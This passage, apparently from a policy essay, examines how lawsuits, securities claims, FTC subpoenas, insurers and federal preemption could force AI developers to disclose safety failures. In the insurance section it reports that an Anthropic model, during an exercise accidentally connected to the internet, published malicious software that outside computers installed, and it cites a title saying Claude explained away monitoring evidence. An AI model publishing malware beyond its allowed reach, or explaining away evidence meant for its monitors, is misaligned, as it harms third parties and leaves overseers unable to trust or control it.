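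Private suits have already brought out information. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI might have published these facts eventually, but the timing suggests that the suit and its publicity led the company to disclose them sooner.

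When private plaintiffs sue a developer, the federal government can file a brief supporting the developer, but it cannot withdraw the claim. The plaintiffs can, and companies often pay them to do so and keep quiet. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by families whose children had died or come to harm after using Character.AI's chatbots, without revealing the terms. Such settlements compensate victims but can leave other users knowing little about what the company's records contained.

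### Shareholders of listed developers

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). If the prospectus misstated an important fact or omitted one that the law required, people who bought those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A known safety failure that threatened Anthropic's business would be such a fact.

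Investors can recover only the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and the shares' value when they sue or the price at which they sold. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, December 2026) reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By December 4 they were about 45% above that price, so an investor who still held them had no loss to claim, even if Anthropic had hidden something.

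Later silence is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the main rule against securities fraud covers a company's silence only when it makes the company's statements misleading. A developer that boasts about its safeguards while concealing their failure therefore faces more legal risk than one that says little, which could discourage detailed safety reports. Investors usually can't demand internal documents until a judge lets their case proceed, so they rely on journalists, employees or victims to find the failure first.

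Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. Boeing's shareholders did this after the two 737 MAX crashes, arguing that the directors had failed to oversee safety. They first used Delaware law to obtain more than 44,000 internal documents. In 2021 a judge let the case continue, noting that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. The Justice Department later dropped its own case against Boeing, but it had no power to drop this one. Delaware has since narrowed shareholders' access to company records.

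The federal government can still weaken investors' position by changing the rules. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided to stop delaying share offerings over company rules that require investors to take their claims to private arbitration, where the evidence usually stays confidential. The Record reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has also said the administration needs to address the commission's four-day rule for disclosing serious cyber incidents. If the commission abandoned that rule, Google and Anthropic would have one less duty to tell the public about a breach, while the memorandum has made it easier to tell the government privately.

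### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC can demand documents and testimony without suing, which gives it an advantage over most other claimants. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation might force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

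These inquiries are evidence that the administration does not simply protect the leading developers. But the commission can close an investigation without publishing what it found, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Force. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, and the Supreme Court later let one of the dismissals take effect while it was still in dispute. A state might uncover less through a lawsuit, but Trump could not end the suit by speaking to the official in charge.

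### What insurers can ask

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions, and can cancel the policy if the answers turn out to be false. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, saying the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. A developer applying for cover has a strong reason to be honest about past failures, even if the government favors it.

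It is unclear whether ordinary insurance policies cover those failures. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, revisits insurance specialist Erin Kenneally's 2025 question of whether a firm's network security policy would pay if customers sued over its own AI agents' unauthorized access or malicious code. A year later the question had become practical. During a security exercise mistakenly connected to the internet, an Anthropic model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies scanning for such software.

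Many insurers have responded by withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. A developer that covers its own claims has no outside insurer to question it about its risks.

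Insurance also does little to encourage public disclosure. Insurers keep what they learn confidential, and liability policies commonly forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent. A developer might therefore delay a frank public statement to protect its coverage. A law requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance would give insurers more influence, but an expected government rescue would weaken that influence, because insurers that expect the state to pay for a catastrophe have less reason to investigate the risk of one.

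### What preemption would remove

The table sets out which claims the federal executive can stop, and which depend on state law that Congress could displace.

| Claim | Who brings it | Can the federal executive stop it? | Would preemption of state AI law affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury suit over a military product | Injured people | Sometimes, by withholding secret evidence | The contractor defense already blocks some |
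| Qui tam suit | Whistleblowers | Yes, by dismissing it | No |
| State suit | Attorneys general | No | Probably, depending on the wording |
| Private injury suit | Victims and families | No | Possibly, depending on the wording |
| Investor suit over a prospectus | Shareholders | No, but it can make arbitration easier | No |
| FTC case | The commission | Yes | No |

Trump's December 2025 order cannot cancel the state suits, and Congress has hesitated to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The order asks the president's advisers to propose a national law that leaves state child safety rules alone. If Congress passed such a law, the eight-state suit over children's use of ChatGPT would have a better chance of surviving than California's suit over the Hugging Face attack.

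The wording of a federal safety law can determine whether injured people can sue, as it did with medical devices. A 1976 law bars states from imposing their own "requirements" on devices that differ from the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a patient's injury suit counted as a state requirement, and it threw out claims over a burst heart catheter because federal regulators had approved the device. A federal licensing system for AI models could have the same effect if Congress used similar language. Victims would then lose the power to demand a developer's records through lawsuits just as the federal government took charge of the developer's safety.

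Patients can still sue over a device if the maker broke a federal rule and state law imposed the same duty. In 2013 a federal appeals court let a man whose pain pump had left him paralyzed sue its maker, Medtronic, for failing to report known dangers to regulators. Other courts have rejected such claims. Congress could settle the question for AI by shielding developers from state suits only over failures they had reported on time and announced publicly. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
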